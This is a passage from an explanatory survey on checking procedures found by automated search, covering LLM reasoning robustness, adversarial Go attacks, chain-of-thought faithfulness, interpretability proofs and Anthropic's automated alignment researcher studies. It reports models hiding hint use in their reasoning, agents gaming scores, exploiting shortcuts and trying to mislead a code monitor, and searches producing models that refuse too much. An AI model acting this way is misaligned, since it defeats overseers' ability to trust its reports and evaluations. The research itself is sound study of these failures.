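| Qwen3-8B (2026 study) | 96.0% | 94.0% | 84.0% |
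| Qwen3-32B (2026 study) | 92.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B (2026 study) | 92.0% | 95.0% | 71.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (2026 study) | 97.0% | 94.0% | 76.0% |

The altered problems are also harder, so the drops in the last column don't prove that the models blindly reused the old method. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% of them to memorised methods, a rough estimate from a small sample. Song and colleagues classified each step of the newer models' solutions into eleven kinds of mathematical move, such as splitting into cases or working backwards. The mix changed more when the original method failed than when it still worked. So the models responded to the change, though they may still have reused an unsuitable method at particular steps.

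In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) made two kinds of changes to 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition for American university students. Renaming the variables slightly lowered the scores of 18 models. Changing the setting while keeping the plan of the proof lowered them much more, and the gap was no smaller for the strongest models.

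Here too, difficulty may explain part of the drop. In one problem, about a buoy made of two cones, the best ratio of height to radius is 2√5/5. With a single cone, the same five steps lead to a cubic equation with no such simple solution.

Changing a famous puzzle so that its answer reverses gives clearer evidence of reuse. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door that hides no prize, and the contestant should switch to the remaining door. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) changes the puzzle so that the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep. The valuable sheep is the real prize, and only the contestant can recognise it. The host opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary one.

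The contestant should now stay. The host always shows the ordinary sheep if the chosen door hides the valuable one, but shows the ordinary one only half the time if the chosen door hides the car. The chosen door therefore hides the valuable sheep with probability 2/3. Several models recommended switching. Across the study, models averaged 96% on standard probability exercises but 59% on 20 counterintuitive ones. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking had the best result on the counterintuitive exercises, at 84%.

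Results for leading models differ from test to test. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict what 684 short programs would do. GPT-5.2 was right for 99.12% of the original inputs but did much worse on altered inputs for the same programs, while Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the altered ones. GPT-5.2 may have memorised some of the original answers. Hao and colleagues report that leading models were largely resilient in tests that changed only how AIME problems were presented. Smaller models can fail completely on such changes. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), Nemotron-7B got every answer wrong on one rearranged layout, writing an average of 27,000 tokens per answer.

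These studies do not cover the models that proved major theorems in the autumn of 2026, so the weakness may be smaller there.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human and learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Although the adversary doesn't play Go well, it wins because KataGo makes serious blunders in positions that rarely arise in ordinary games, mostly involving large ring-shaped groups of stones. The same strategy beat other superhuman programs, and human experts could use it to beat them without a computer's help.

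In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was already in place: KataGo's developers had added hand-made examples of the problem positions to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds, in which an adversary looked for weaknesses and KataGo then learned to counter them. For the third, they trained a new program using a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

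The first two defences worked well against the original adversary, but newly trained adversaries still won many games. A Go program's strength depends on how much it searches before each move, which is measured in visits. For KataGo, 64 visits are enough to be superhuman.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Visits per move by the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
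| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of training | 42% | 65,536 |

The 81% and 42% figures come from different adversaries. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports that the adversary with the 81% win rate won only 4% of games when the defended program used 4,096 visits. The adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*. More search therefore helped, but some adversaries remained effective at very high visit counts. The program with the vision transformer lost to the original strategy, so the older type of network was not the cause of the weakness.

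The defences also increased the computing power needed to find a new weakness, but the adversary that won 81% of games still used less than 5% of what had gone into training the defended program. Most of the successful adversaries relied on variations of the same ring-shaped groups, which human players find easy to handle. KataGo had learned to handle the examples it saw but not the general pattern.

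### When a search finds nothing

A run of random tests without failures puts a bound on a procedure's error rate, but an incomplete search without failures does not. It shows only that one searcher, with a certain amount of computing power, found nothing. UTBoost exposed weak tests in 10 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks, and anyone who stopped there could have concluded that the tests for the other 490 were sound.

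In the Go experiments, some versions of the defended program also seemed robust at first. Adversaries trained against the versions from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds of training did relatively poorly, but the final adversary, which Tseng and colleagues trained for longer, beat all of these versions. They conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training and that these versions were no more robust than the last one.

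Repairing the known failures doesn't prove a procedure reliable either. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a learned searcher to find quantum computer errors that a neural network fails to correct. Retraining cut successful attacks on the network's main weak point from 36,610 to 1,339 but lowered its ordinary accuracy from about 96% to 94.5%. A new searcher, trained from scratch, then found a different weak point. György and colleagues describe a similar cycle in language models, where developers add training data after each discovered failure and people then find new problems of the same kind.

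One way to measure a searcher's strength is to plant known faults and count how many it finds. Software engineers have used this method, called mutation testing, to judge test suites since the 1970s, and the deliberately wrong patches in SWE-ABS are a modern form of it. A searcher that misses many planted faults probably misses real ones too. But real faults can be harder to find than planted ones, so catching every planted fault does not put a bound on the failures that remain.

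## Reading the procedure itself

An adversarial search can find an input on which a procedure fails, but it doesn't explain the failure or show where else to expect one. Examining how the procedure works sometimes does. For example, the rule "n is prime if it divides 2^n − 2" wrongly accepts 341. Anyone who understands why can name another number the rule wrongly accepts, the 103-digit 2^341 − 1, which random tests would almost certainly miss.

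Reading a procedure can also give a reason to expect it to work on untested inputs, as it did for AlphaDev's sorting routines, whose instructions only compare and copy values. But an explanation of a procedure can sound right, fit everything its author has seen and still be false, so it needs its own tests, whether it describes code, a model's written reasoning or a network's weights.

### Code

Program search returns readable code, but a reader can follow every line without understanding the method. FunSearch's packing rule for Weibull items is only a few lines long, yet Herrmann and Pallez had to run experiments to find out what it does.

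The words in a program can also mislead. A search scores what a program does, so nothing in the search keeps variable names and comments accurate. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), names misled Google's model Gemma 3 27B when it had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. Calling randomNum(10, 2) therefore adds 2 to a whole number from 0 to 9, giving a result from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, the model misstated this range, for example as 2 to 9.

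The model might be unable to trace the arithmetic, or the names max and min might mislead it. Karvonen and colleagues renamed the parameters to a and b, which leaves the arithmetic unchanged, and the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not.

One general standard is that an explanation is good if it helps someone predict what will happen when the input changes. Explanations of evolved programs can meet this standard too. For example, a proposed explanation of FunSearch's eleven-branch packing rule is that it "keeps room for later items", but this counts as evidence only when a reader derives a testable prediction from it. One such prediction is that the rule should lose to best fit on short sequences, and it does.

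### Written reasoning

A reasoning model's transcript describes a procedure for reaching the answer, but it is itself an output of the network and may omit things the answer depends on. To test this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

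In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. Among responses that a hint had changed, the share that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young's exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. By Young's keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers, so an auditor who sees only the answers would miss most of them.

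Chen and colleagues also studied a case closer to procedures discovered by RLVR. When models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, a result Young also cites.

A model can easily use these simple hints without mentioning them. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, compared them with hints that a model has to work out, such as an arithmetic expression whose result points to an answer. They tested eleven models, each on 60 questions it could already answer. Every model followed the simple hints more often than chance. The rate at which models followed them without saying so exceeded chance by 3 percentage points for the most forthcoming models and by 38 for GPT-5.5. With the harder hints, this excess fell close to zero for most models but was still 17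 points for Qwen3.5-122B.

The likely reason is that a model can't do a long calculation in one pass through the network, so it has to write the steps down. However, some models may have been unable to decode the harder hints, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Models also differ in how long a calculation they can do without writing out the steps. Writing out the steps of a multi-digit multiplication raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. So a calculation that has to appear in one model's transcript may not have to appear in another's.

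Dhoot and colleagues also tested successive training stages of one open model, OLMo 3. Training it to imitate given solutions made it follow hints much more often, but it usually disclosed doing so. The next stage, training on preferences between responses, made it less likely to disclose the hints it followed, and the final RLVR stage did not reverse this change.

A transcript can also contain steps that had no effect. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's effect by resampling. They had the model continue 50 times from the text before the step and 50 times from the text after it, and compared how often it reached its original answer. Pang and Wang use the same change in probability for credit, but with the correct answer as the target instead of the model's own. In one geometry solution, two steps both began by suggesting that there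 might be a mistake. The first changed nothing, while the second found a sign error in the position of one point and raised the probability of the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

Language models that read the transcripts identified the influential steps better than a simple baseline, but much less well than the data allowed. Training a model for this task helped a lot on responses with wrong answers but much less on responses with correct answers, which are the ones outcome rewards reinforce.

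A score of zero doesn't prove that a step was useless. If a model would always divide 16 and 64 by 16, writing that step doesn't change the model's chance of success, even though the answer depends on the division. Still, *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), which uses a different causal score, also reports that only a small subset of steps influences the final answer.

Transcripts are therefore most trustworthy when the model can't solve the task without writing out its reasoning. A transcript that doesn't mention a shortcut is weak evidence that the model took none. If auditors had tested the model that Pang and Wang trained on string puzzles only on familiar tasks, they would have approved a strategy that the model often abandoned on harder ones. A better audit changes the task, removes suspected cues and checks whether the answers change as the written reasoning implies.

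### A network that learned to add on a circle

A network's weights are numbers with no readable steps. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for structure in the weights and then test whether that structure produces the network's output. The standard example is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023).

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means returning the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, for a and b from 0 to 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking", a term Sun and colleagues later used in their work on Manufactoria puzzles.

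The network had learned to add by turning. On a clock with 113 hours, moving 100 hours from 0 and then another 50 leads to 37, which is 150 − 113. The network represents each number as an angle on such a clock. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine them into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
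3. For every possible answer c, calculate cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. Add up the results for several values of k, and return the c with the highest total.

The cosine in step 3 equals 1 for the right answer and is smaller for every other c, because 113 is prime. One value of k would be enough in exact arithmetic, but some wrong answers score very close to 1. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is 112/113 of a full turn. The network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the five cosines add up to 5 for the right answer and 1.4 for the answer that is off by 8.

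Nanda and colleagues first saw this algorithm as patterns in the weights. The part of the network that encodes the input numbers used only six frequencies (values of k), and the later parts used five of them. The final map from neurons to answers consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The formulas in step 2 explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity along these ten directions.

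Patterns can be by-products, so they also intervened on the network:

| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Remove any one of the five frequencies from the output | rises sharply |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies | falls by 70% |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple wave formulas | rises by 3% |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' activity | rises to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73) |

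The second row is the most informative, because if the network had also relied on a method missing from the account, removing everything outside the account should have hurt its performance.

The account also explained the late jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues tracked the training loss with the five frequencies removed, which shows how much the network relies on them. The network memorised for the first 1,400 passes, then gradually shifted to the circle method until about pass 9,400, while its loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then cleared out the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. At pass 9,000, the network would have failed a held-out test even though most of the general method was already in place. However, this way of tracking progress works only after training, because it requires knowing which frequencies the finished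 network uses.

The account didn't explain how the neurons carry out the multiplications in step 2. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains this by describing the neurons as approximating an integral with a sum. It also cites work by Zhong and colleagues in which networks learned either this "clock" algorithm or another called "pizza", depending on how much their design relied on attention. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can also produce a different circuit for the same task. A reading of one network therefore may not hold for another, even if both answer every question correctly.

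### Compact proofs

Interventions test an account only on the inputs tried. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such an account to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all inputs. The proof consists of a program that computes a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network of that design, this number never exceeds the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of calculation the program does.

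Researchers trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The simplest way to check a network is to run it on all 64^4 = 16,777,216 inputs. This gives its exact accuracy, but each extra number in the input multiplies the number of cases by 64.

Inspection showed that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one less, and copy what they attend to. Between 20 and 19, for example, 20 gets about 77% of the attention. The order in which the numbers appear hardly matters.

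The first shortcut uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For the input (7, 12, 30, 20), the program checks simpler inputs that keep the largest number and the last one and contain at most one other value, such as (7, 7, 30, 20) and (12, 12, 30, 20). Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on all of these, it is right on the original. The number of cases then scales with 64³ instead of 64⁴. The program also assumes the worst order of the input numbers instead of trying every order.

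Shorter proofs use more of the account. They treat attention as depending only on a number's size and assume that everything else in the network takes its most harmful value. This assumption can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the margin of the right answer is the sum of two parts, y and −y, where y runs from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0, but a program that minimises each part separately uses y = 0 in the first and y = 10 in the second, and gets −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average of the second part, for each y, into the first. This doubled the bound in their shorter proofs.

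| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy, average of 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without moving averages | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof further weakens the guarantee much more. The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors in different parts of the network might add up in the worst possible way, and the proof has to allow for that even if they mostly cancel in practice. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee too weak to be useful.

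If a proof of a network's accuracy is built on a wrong explanation of how the network works, its guarantee will be weak rather than false. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used this in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* to compare explanations of small networks that combine permutations of five objects. Two earlier teams had published different explanations. Wu and colleagues trained 100 such networks and turned one of these explanations into a proof, which guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. A proof based on their own explanation, which unifies the earlier two, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and took about a third as long as running every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and closer inspection showed that many of these did not work as the explanation described.

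They also repeated an earlier team's interventions on a network for which that team's explanation could not be true. The results were in the same direction as before, so the interventions would not have shown that the explanation was false. A weak bound doesn't refute an explanation either, because translating the explanation into a proof may have made the bound weaker than necessary.

### Larger models

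The networks in these proofs are small enough to test on every input. A language model has far too many inputs for that, and nobody has yet obtained a useful bound for a whole one. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate such a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers with one list of features. On a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the method gave meaningful bounds within a single layer of neurons but not for the full model.

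Errors can grow as they pass from layer to layer. If each layer can double the error it receives, an error of 0.001 can reach about 1,000 after 20 layers. *BlockCert* (2025) contains a theorem, checked in Lean, that adds up such errors across a model, and applies it to TinyLlama, a small language model. But it measures each block's error instead of proving a bound on it, so the total is not guaranteed to hold for all inputs.

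On larger models, researchers usually read features from a stand-in network that imitates one layer, and these readings can be fragile. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) reworded sentences and compared the 20 strongest features before and after in five families of open models. When they replaced one word with a synonym, about 11 to 18 of the 20 features stayed the same on average, depending on the model and type of stand-in. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, about 5 to 14 did. In one example, the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen changed to features about workplace culture.

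The stand-ins are only part of the cause, because GPT-2 itself changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the one-word replacements. Ladner and Althoff also built a verifier that bounds the gap between a stand-in and one layer of the model for every input in a small region around a sentence. For one layer of GPT-2, retraining the stand-in cut this bound by about 90%, but the verifier could still guarantee the survival of only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly extends findings about attention from one input to a bounded set of inputs.

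The most practical test of reading a model's internals is whether it helps anyone predict the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a transcript from a model and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter a particular behaviour. The agent could also use one of three tools that describe the model's internal activity in words. None of the tools improved on the transcript alone for either of the two models examined, whether the agent was built on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions contained an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests on models trained to hide a particular quirk.

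## Reports from automated research and production systems

Developers can also use a discovered procedure in practice and measure the results. This tests it on the tasks its users care about, but the people who report the results usually built the procedure, and outsiders often can't check the numbers. Three cases are reported in enough detail to examine: two 2026 studies at Anthropic in which AI agents searched for training methods, and Google's use of AlphaEvolve.

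### Performance gap recovered

Weak-to-strong supervision is the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. Researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. The weak teacher was a language model with 0.5 billion weights, and the strong student had 4 billion. On the main dataset, the student had to learn which of two chatbot responses is better. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments, and shared results and code with one another.

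Their score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

"Student" is the student's accuracy after training with the new method, "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the same student's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 75% has a PGR of (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A student as accurate as its teacher scores 0, and a less accurate one has a negative score.

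Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. With the accuracies in the example, the student would score 64.6% with the best human-tuned method and 79.4% with the agents' method.

Wen and colleagues measured the PGR of 0.97 on test data that the agents didn't train on, some of it from different datasets. However, the agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. The researchers acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set. The statistical bound for a single test doesn't hold after many submissions when later ones depend on earlier scores, so the 0.97 is weak evidence that the method works elsewhere.

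### Transfer to mathematics, code and production

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on datasets in which the student judges whether a mathematical solution or a program is correct. They could retune numerical settings but not change the methods. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the best human-tuned result was about half as high. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

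The second method relied heavily on the student's judgements before any training, and these were much weaker on code than on mathematics. Someone who understood the method could have predicted the failure by checking those judgements first. Because of the retuning, the successful transfers show only that a method can be adapted to new data, not that it works unchanged.

The production test used a different method, which had scored 0.78 on the chat data. This method corrects the teacher's labels before the student trains on them. For each example, it estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong and combines this with the student's initial prediction. Suppose the teacher labels response A as better, and teachers are right 60% of the time on examples of this kind, whichever response is better. If the student initially gives A a 10% chance of being better, the odds for A are (0.6/0.4) × (0.1/0.9)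 = 1/6, or a probability of about 14%. The method then trains the student mostly towards B. After training, it repeats the calculation with the student's new predictions.

Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences between responses. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect the gain was small because they measured the model's initial opinions by asking for a single letter, A or B. These opinions were too weak to correct many labels, and the researchers didn't try other ways of measuring them.

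A single failed attempt can't show whether the method or the measurement was at fault. It also provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. According to Anthropic's summary, the production test used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe using the method that scored 0.78.

### Shortcuts that survived a change of distribution

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some exploited accidental patterns in the datasets, some bypassed the teacher, and some gamed the scoring system. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these shortcuts, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used shortcuts.

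For each kind of task, the researchers prepared two test sets, one similar to the training data and one deliberately different. The different set used questions from another source for mathematics and harder problems for code. Methods that depended on patterns in the training data should have failed on the different set, but they did well on it in both mathematics and code.

This is probably because the researchers changed the questions but assembled the rest of the data in the same way. For example, if the correct solutions in a collection tend to be longer than the incorrect ones, a method that labels long solutions as correct would work on both easy and hard problems, as long as the same people collected the solutions in the same way. It would fail on a dataset that somebody else had built if length was unrelated to correctness in that dataset.

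Wen and colleagues conclude that this kind of test can't reliably detect shortcuts. They recommend searching on several datasets and domains at once, then testing the winning methods on entirely new datasets. Their transfer test comes close to this, because the agents developed the two methods on chat data, where the researchers had found shortcuts hardest to exploit.

### Several benchmarks in one score

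In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe a larger study, published in August, with agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), deception (giving a false answer under pressure to a question the model otherwise answers correctly) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method was a program that trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

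The design addresses most of the problems from April.

| Problem in the April study | Change in the August study | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Methods suited one dataset | The score combines three to five benchmarks | The agents knew which benchmarks these were |
| Scores revealed information about the test labels | Agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions | Scores still steered the search |
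| The test set became a validation set | A hidden benchmark and a separate audit came after the search | A language model both ran and graded the audit |
| Agents used unexpected shortcuts | One monitor read the code before training, and another read the agents' records afterwards | The monitors were language models too |
| A method showed no clear gain on a large model | Researchers repeated the best methods on models up to 4.7 times larger | The largest of these had 14 billion weights |

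For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed. The combined score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the n-th root of the product of n fractions. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.081, or 43%. If it closes nothing on one of them, the score is zero, so a method can't win by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring another.

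The best scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For all ten failures, the method with the highest search score also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw.

Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they treat it as a validation set for that choice. Their final test was Petri, an auditing tool in which a language model invents scenarios, talks to the trained model and grades its worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every type of failure and conversation length. The gains held when the researchers used the methods to train larger models.

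### What happens with only one benchmark

An experiment by Chen and colleagues directly supports the use of several benchmarks. They ran a search on prompt injection that scored methods on a single benchmark and otherwise differed little from the full search. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on the two other prompt-injection benchmarks that the full search had used.

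They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three benchmarks. On measures a team had not worked on, its winning method changed scores by an average of no more than 0.03 in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. FunSearch's packing rules for Weibull items had similarly specialised when the search used a single distribution of sizes.

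A higher score on several benchmarks doesn't guarantee a better audit result. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods at different ranks by search score. Lower audit scores are better.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

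The median method gained nearly as much as the winner, and on deception the difference between them is within the margin of error. Perhaps the later part of the search mostly fitted the benchmarks, or further gains exist but are too small to detect with 100 audits per method. Testing four methods on each of two failures isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Cheating and lucky scores

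After each run, a monitor read the agents' full records, including their reasoning. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%), and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. In 26 of the 39, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. The others mostly involved training data that imitated a benchmark or attempts to mislead the monitor that approved the code. One of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed, but none became a reported result.

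The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitor found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to write about such attempts in its reasoning. Future models may not do so. Chen and colleagues also point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The researchers did not plant violations, as in mutation testing, to measure how many the monitor would miss.

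Luck also inflates the best score in a search, even when no method cheats. If 150 equally good methods are scored with a random error whose standard deviation is 3 points, the highest score will be about 8 points above the true value on average. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, so their best search scores are probably too high. The hidden benchmark and the audit are less affected because the search did not use them.

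The same bias weakens the comparison with people. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had proposed ideas. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents could do so for days, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

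### Side effects that the score leaves out

A method can reduce an unwanted behaviour by making the model less useful. Chen and colleagues therefore tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of these lay entirely below the untrained model's.

This check detects only large losses. Each test had 200 to 300 questions, so a model could lose about 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass. In all ten failures, the reported method lowered the score for following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but ten out of ten probably are not, so the methods very likely make models worse at following instructions.

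In a search on a larger model, with 32 billion weights, twelve agents worked for a week, using a Petri audit of ten kinds of behaviour as the score. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 but failed a check the researchers had added for refusing harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check reached 21.6. Of 73 rejected submissions, 69 refused too much. Without that check, the search would have produced a model that seemed much safer mainly because it refused more often.

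### An early version of Claude Opus 4.8

The April study tested whether a method would carry over from small models to a production model. In August, Chen and colleagues ran a new search on the production model itself. They had agents running Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agents could only create training data, not new training methods. They tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap between the early version's audit score and a perfect one. The released Claude Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72%.

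These two figures are less comparable than they look. The search used Petri for scoring, which left no held-out test, and the 65% is the best of many attempts. The agents worked only on the ten behaviours that the audit measured, but production training also has to cover others. The result shows that a small dataset can greatly change a leading model's audit scores, but not that it could replace the rest of the training.

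Two further questions remain open for all the August methods. Some failures are so rare or new that no benchmark exists for them, so agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether further reinforcement learning on other tasks would undo the gains.

### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

Google's engineers used AlphaEvolve on systems where a mistake would cost money immediately. One is Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Assigning jobs is a bin-packing problem in which each item has two sizes, because each job needs a certain amount of processing power and memory. If a machine runs out of one while it still has plenty of the other, the leftover can't be used, and engineers call it stranded.

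AlphaEvolve started from the existing rule and found a short formula. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing power that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg gives the job to the machine with the highest score, subject to its other objectives. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory.

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
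|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 4 | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |
| C | 8 | 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |

Machine B scores lowest because the job would take half its cores but only an eighth of its memory, which makes stranded memory more likely. The sum of m/c and c/m is smallest, at 2, when the shares are equal. Among machines with equal shares, the formula gives a higher score to the one with more room, much like the worst-fit rule for ordinary bin packing. The published code calls c and m "residuals", which suggests what is left over, but each is the share that the job uses.

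Novikov and colleagues describe four checks on the rule. First, during the search, a simulator scored candidates on historical records of jobs and machines. Second, engineers tested the winner on recent records that the search had not used, and it beat the rule then in production. Third, the rule had a limited role. Borg first determines which machines can run a job, and the rule only ranks those, so an error in it could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine that can't run it. Finally, Google rolled the rule out to all its data centres and measured the result. On average, it recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources, in line with the simulator's results.

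The rule was tested on recent records of the kind of work it would soon face. Only Google used it, so it didn't need to work in other companies' data centres. But Google's own jobs and machines change over time, so the 0.7% needs to be measured repeatedly.

### Circuits, chip software and compiled code

Three other uses in the same paper had different checks, depending on what could go wrong.

| Use | How engineers checked correctness | Reported gain |
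|---|---|---|
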